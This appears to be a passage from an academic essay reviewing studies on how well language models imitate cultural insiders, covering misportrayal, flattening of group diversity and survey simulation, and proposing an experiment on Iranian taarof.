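In these two studies, each scene has one right answer. But insiders often disagree about a thick concept, and then a simple accuracy score can be misleading. Suppose 60 out of 100 people would call it tactless to tell the despairing novelist that his ending does not work, and 40 would not. Suppose also that we ask a model to answer as each person in turn, without telling it anything that distinguishes them.

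A model that says "tactless" every time matches 60 of the 100 people, even though it leaves out everyone in the minority. If it instead says "tactless" at random 60% of the time, it reproduces the disagreement but matches only about 52 people, because 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52.

A model could also get the percentages right but give reasons only an outsider would give. It might have 60 people condemn the remark because "in our culture we never criticise anyone", which nobody who values tact would say. So we need to ask separately whether a model matches the majority, whether it reproduces the insiders' disagreement, and whether it gives the reasons insiders would give or an outsider's idea of them.

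### Speaking as a member or about one

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) compared models with insiders and outsiders in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*. They recruited 3,200 people in the United States and studied 16 identities, including Black women, Generation Z and people with impaired vision. Some participants answered as themselves, and others answered as they imagined a member of another group would. Four models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, answered in the same roles. The researchers ran the models in the summer of 2023, so the numbers are mainly of historical interest, but few later studies have asked outsiders to imitate group members.

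One question was what it is like to have a given identity in American society today. Six measures of similarity and four models gave 24 comparisons for each identity. The models' answers were reliably closer to the outsiders' imitations than to the members' own answers in 23 comparisons for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. When a model had to discuss immigration as a person with impaired vision, it began, "While I may not be able to visually observe". A sighted person asked to play the part might well start like that, but someone who has been blind for years is more likely to go straight to immigration.

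Wang and colleagues call this misportrayal and plausibly attribute it to how seldom people state their identity when they write. A blind woman who posts a recipe for lentil soup probably doesn't mention that she is blind, whereas an article about blind people mentions blindness repeatedly. A model trained on both will associate "blind woman" mostly with the article. In line with this, the models usually sounded more like Black participants when the prompt gave a name such as Darnell Pierre instead of the label "Black man".

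The models also gave much less varied answers than people did, which Wang and colleagues call flattening. Researchers sorted the answers into five categories, and 100 answers from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 typically covered only three. When playing non-binary people, the models repeatedly produced complaints that others ignored their pronouns. A human participant wrote that it was "a bit complicated" and that they used both "he" and "they".

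Wang and colleagues blame flattening on the way models learn, because training rewards a model for giving a high probability to likely text. This can't be the whole explanation. For each word, the training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next. Suppose 70% of writers continue a sentence one way and 30% another way. A model that gives these continuations probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 has an average penalty of

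−(0.7 × ln 0.7 + 0.3 × ln 0.3) ≈ 0.61.

A flattened model that gives them probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 has an average penalty of about 1.39, because it does so badly on the 30%. Training on text therefore pushes a model towards the real mixture. Post-training is a more likely cause of the flattening, and Wang and colleagues suspect it in the GPT models. All four of their models had gone through some post-training. Making the output more random did not solve the problem, because GPT-4 was writing nonsense by the time its wording was as varied as people's.

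### People who do not exist

Newer models can come close to the percentages in a survey. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) reports an average error of 0.061, without any interviews, on opinion surveys of kinds the model had been trained on. This means about 6 in 100 simulated answers would have to change for the percentages to match.

A simulation can match a community's percentages on each question and still produce people unlike anyone in it. In one village, half the women might cover before their uncles and disapprove of taking jobs in town, while the other half do neither. A simulation could get both percentages right by tossing a coin for each answer, but about half of its women would then combine the answers in a way that no woman in the village does.

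Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, devised a measure that catches this. For each real person, they find the simulated person with the most similar set of answers and note how far apart the two are. They take the 95th percentile of these distances, so that the figure reflects the people whom the simulation represents worst. Then they divide it by the same figure for the distance from each real person to the nearest other real person:

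coverage gap = (distance from real people to simulated people) ÷ (distance from real people to other real people)

Kumagae and Kaneko had six models answer 100 questions from each of two surveys of Americans. A gap of 1 means the simulation represents people as well as a second sample of real people would.

| Source of the simulated people | Gap, values survey | Gap, election survey |
|---|---|---|
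| Six language models | 1.20–1.28 | 1.28–1.37 |
| The same models, after correcting their percentages | 1.13–1.15 | 1.18–1.23 |
| Each answer drawn separately from the real percentages | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| A statistical model that also links pairs of questions | 1.04 | 1.09 |

The third row shows the coin-tossing village, which had the real percentages from the start. It did better than every language model until the researchers used those percentages to correct the models' own. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro mostly did better than the smaller models from the same companies, but neither did as well as the statistical model in the last row.

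The models went wrong in two ways. Llama 3.3 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite produced typical people and left out unusual ones, which is flattening. On the election survey, GPT-5.4 nano produced people unlike anyone in the sample. Kumagae and Kaneko connect this second error with misportrayal, but the two are not quite the same, because some real people fit an outsider's stereotype and a strange mixture of answers need not match any stereotype.

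In *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tested how well models predict particular people's answers. They gave GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 personas built from facts about members of a Dutch survey panel, in some versions including the members' earlier answers, and asked the models to predict the members' later answers. GPT-5.4 matched 48% of answers in the main survey with no information about the person, while the best persona matched 54%. The personas improved the overall distribution of answers much more. For GPT-5.4, its distance from the real distribution fell from 0.53 to 0.31, where 0 is a perfect fit.

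The personas did best on questions that most people answer alike, and worst on divisive questions and on people with unusual opinions. They also failed to reproduce the groups that the real respondents fell into. This is discouraging for using them to understand thick concepts, because an observer most needs help with the cases insiders disagree about.

### Two hours of conversation

A model might do better if it were given people's own accounts of themselves. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interviewer talk with 1,052 Americans for about two hours each about their life stories and views on society. In the latest version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 used each interview to predict that person's answers to the General Social Survey, which covers topics such as religion, family and confidence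 in institutions. The participants retook the survey two weeks later to measure how consistent their own answers were.

| How the answers were predicted | Answers matched |
|---|---|
| The most common answer for everyone | 59.3% |
| Claude, from demographic facts | 60.4% |
| Claude, from the interview | 69.4% |
| Claude, from the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| A smaller model with the same information, trained on other participants' answers | 75.2% |
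| The participants themselves, two weeks later | 79.5% |

The interview helped Claude a good deal, but knowing someone's age, sex, race and so on hardly helped. Park says in Stanford HAI's *AI Agents Simulate 1052 Individuals' Personalities with Impressive Accuracy* that interviews include people's idiosyncrasies, so the models rely less often on generalisations about race.

An earlier version of the study became known for a figure of 85%. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains that this was the simulations' accuracy as a share of the participants' own consistency, not the percentage of people's answers they matched. On that scale, the 72.8% in the table becomes about 92%, but giving everyone the most common answer would score about 75%.

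Combining interviews and survey answers also reduced flattening, in which simulated answers vary too little and fit too neatly into liberal and conservative packages. It closed 57% of the gap in variation and 60% of the gap in ideological sorting. But it did not help predict what people did with real money in economic games, where the simulated people stayed more rational than the real ones. Being able to predict what a woman will say about generosity may therefore not be enough to predict whether she will lend money to a cousin.

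### The missing experiment

None of these studies chose its cases by writing down the best available rule and looking for situations where the rule and the insiders' concerns give different answers. The table shows what each study tests.

| Study | Matching the usual verdict | Insiders' disagreement | An outsider's picture | Cases where rule and point come apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadr and colleagues | Yes, against written expectations | No | Partly, through the non-Iranians and the gender pairs | A few, such as the tea |
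| Sakhaeirad and colleagues | Yes, against the researchers' answers | No | No | No |
| Wang and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Kumagae and Kaneko | No | Yes | No | No |
| Jia and colleagues | Person by person | Yes | No | No |
| Park and colleagues | Person by person | Yes | No | No |

Taarof would be a good concept for the missing experiment, since researchers already have scenes and a human baseline. A first rule might be to decline twice and accept the third time. The researchers would then write scenes in which the rule might fail. In one, a host offers water to a guest who is close to fainting after walking for hours in the heat. In another, a taxi driver says "Be my guest" to a passenger who has just told him, in tears, that her father has died. Would insisting on paying be gracious, or would it reject his sympathy? The researchers should ask perhaps 50 Iranians, one at a time,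 and keep every answer.

The researchers should also ask 50 people who know about taarof only from a guidebook to answer as Iranians would. A model would then get three scores. The first is how often it agrees with the Iranian majority on scenes where the rule fails. The second is how far its split of answers on each scene is from the panel's. If 60% of the panel say she should insist and the model gives that answer every time, it is off by 40 points. The third uses only the scenes where most Iranians give a different answer from most guidebook readers, and counts how often the model's answer matches each group's.

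The scenes would have to be new. *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a review of psychological tests on models, warns that a model may repeat memorised answers if the test items were in its training data. The taarof scenes have been public since 2025, so a high score on them from a 2026 model would be hard to interpret.

Finally, the researchers could vary what they tell the model beforehand. One version of the prompt would contain 20 practice scenes with the Iranians' verdicts. A second would add the rule, and a third would instead add an Iranian's one-sentence explanation of each verdict, such as "He wanted to do something for her, and she should let him." If the explanations helped most on scenes where the rule fails, the model would be using what the Iranians care about.

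### What success would show

A model might pass this test without doing anything like imagining. In the study by Park and colleagues, a collection of decision trees, which sort people by simple questions about their other answers, matched 72.6% of the survey answers. Claude, which was also given the interviews, matched 72.8%. The trees had an advantage because they learned from other participants' answers to the questions they had to predict. But they couldn't read anyone's life story or imagine anyone's outlook.

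The trees would not help with the taxi driver, because they need many earlier answers to the same question. A model that judged him and other unfamiliar cases as Iranians do would have done something harder, but this would still not refute McDowell, because its training text is full of Iranians' praise and blame. The model might be applying their concerns or combining remembered judgments. Either way, a human observer could not copy it, because he doesn't have time to read that much.

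### What failure would show

A model's failure doesn't show that nobody can learn such a concept from text, either. *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés* (2026) suggests that models did badly at taarof because they had learned mostly from other languages, and so from other expectations about how people behave. But when Sadr and colleagues put the same scenes to the models in Persian, DeepSeek V3's score on those that called for taarof rose from 37% to 69%, and GPT-4o's rose by 33 points. The models had evidently learned more than their first scores reflected, since a model with no knowledge of taarof could not have gained so much from a change of language. Just 12 worked examples also raised Llama 3's score from 37% to 58%.

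Extra training on a community's writing doesn't always make a model better at judging its customs. Sakhaeirad and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 and Dorna 2, a version of it with extra training on Persian writing. Dorna 2 accepted 91% of the scenes that followed a custom, compared with 63% for Llama 3.1, but it rejected only 30% of the breaches, compared with 73%. Its average across the two kinds of scene was about 60%, down from 68%. Sakhaeirad and colleagues think this is because Persian texts usually mention customs with approval, so the model learned to approve whenever one came up. Perhaps the extra training instead made it more likely to say yes to any question. Asking it yes-or-no questions about an unrelated subject, such as plumbing, would help to settle this.

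Training as an assistant may also make models worse at playing insiders. An assistant should accept a kind offer with thanks and ask plainly for what it needs, and these habits led the models to fail in the Iranian scenes. The main comparisons in these studies all used models that already had this kind of training. Researchers could measure its effect by giving the same scenes to a base model and to the assistant made from it.

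For *hasham*, scarce training data is probably the bigger problem. As Wang and colleagues point out, training text is unlikely to represent cultures that rely on oral tradition. Much of what an old woman of the Awlad 'Ali knows about modesty is in stories and poems that she recites to other women, and few of these will be online. If a model misjudged the bare face in the tent, we should first give it a few hundred pages of such women talking at length in Arabic, and then ask it again.
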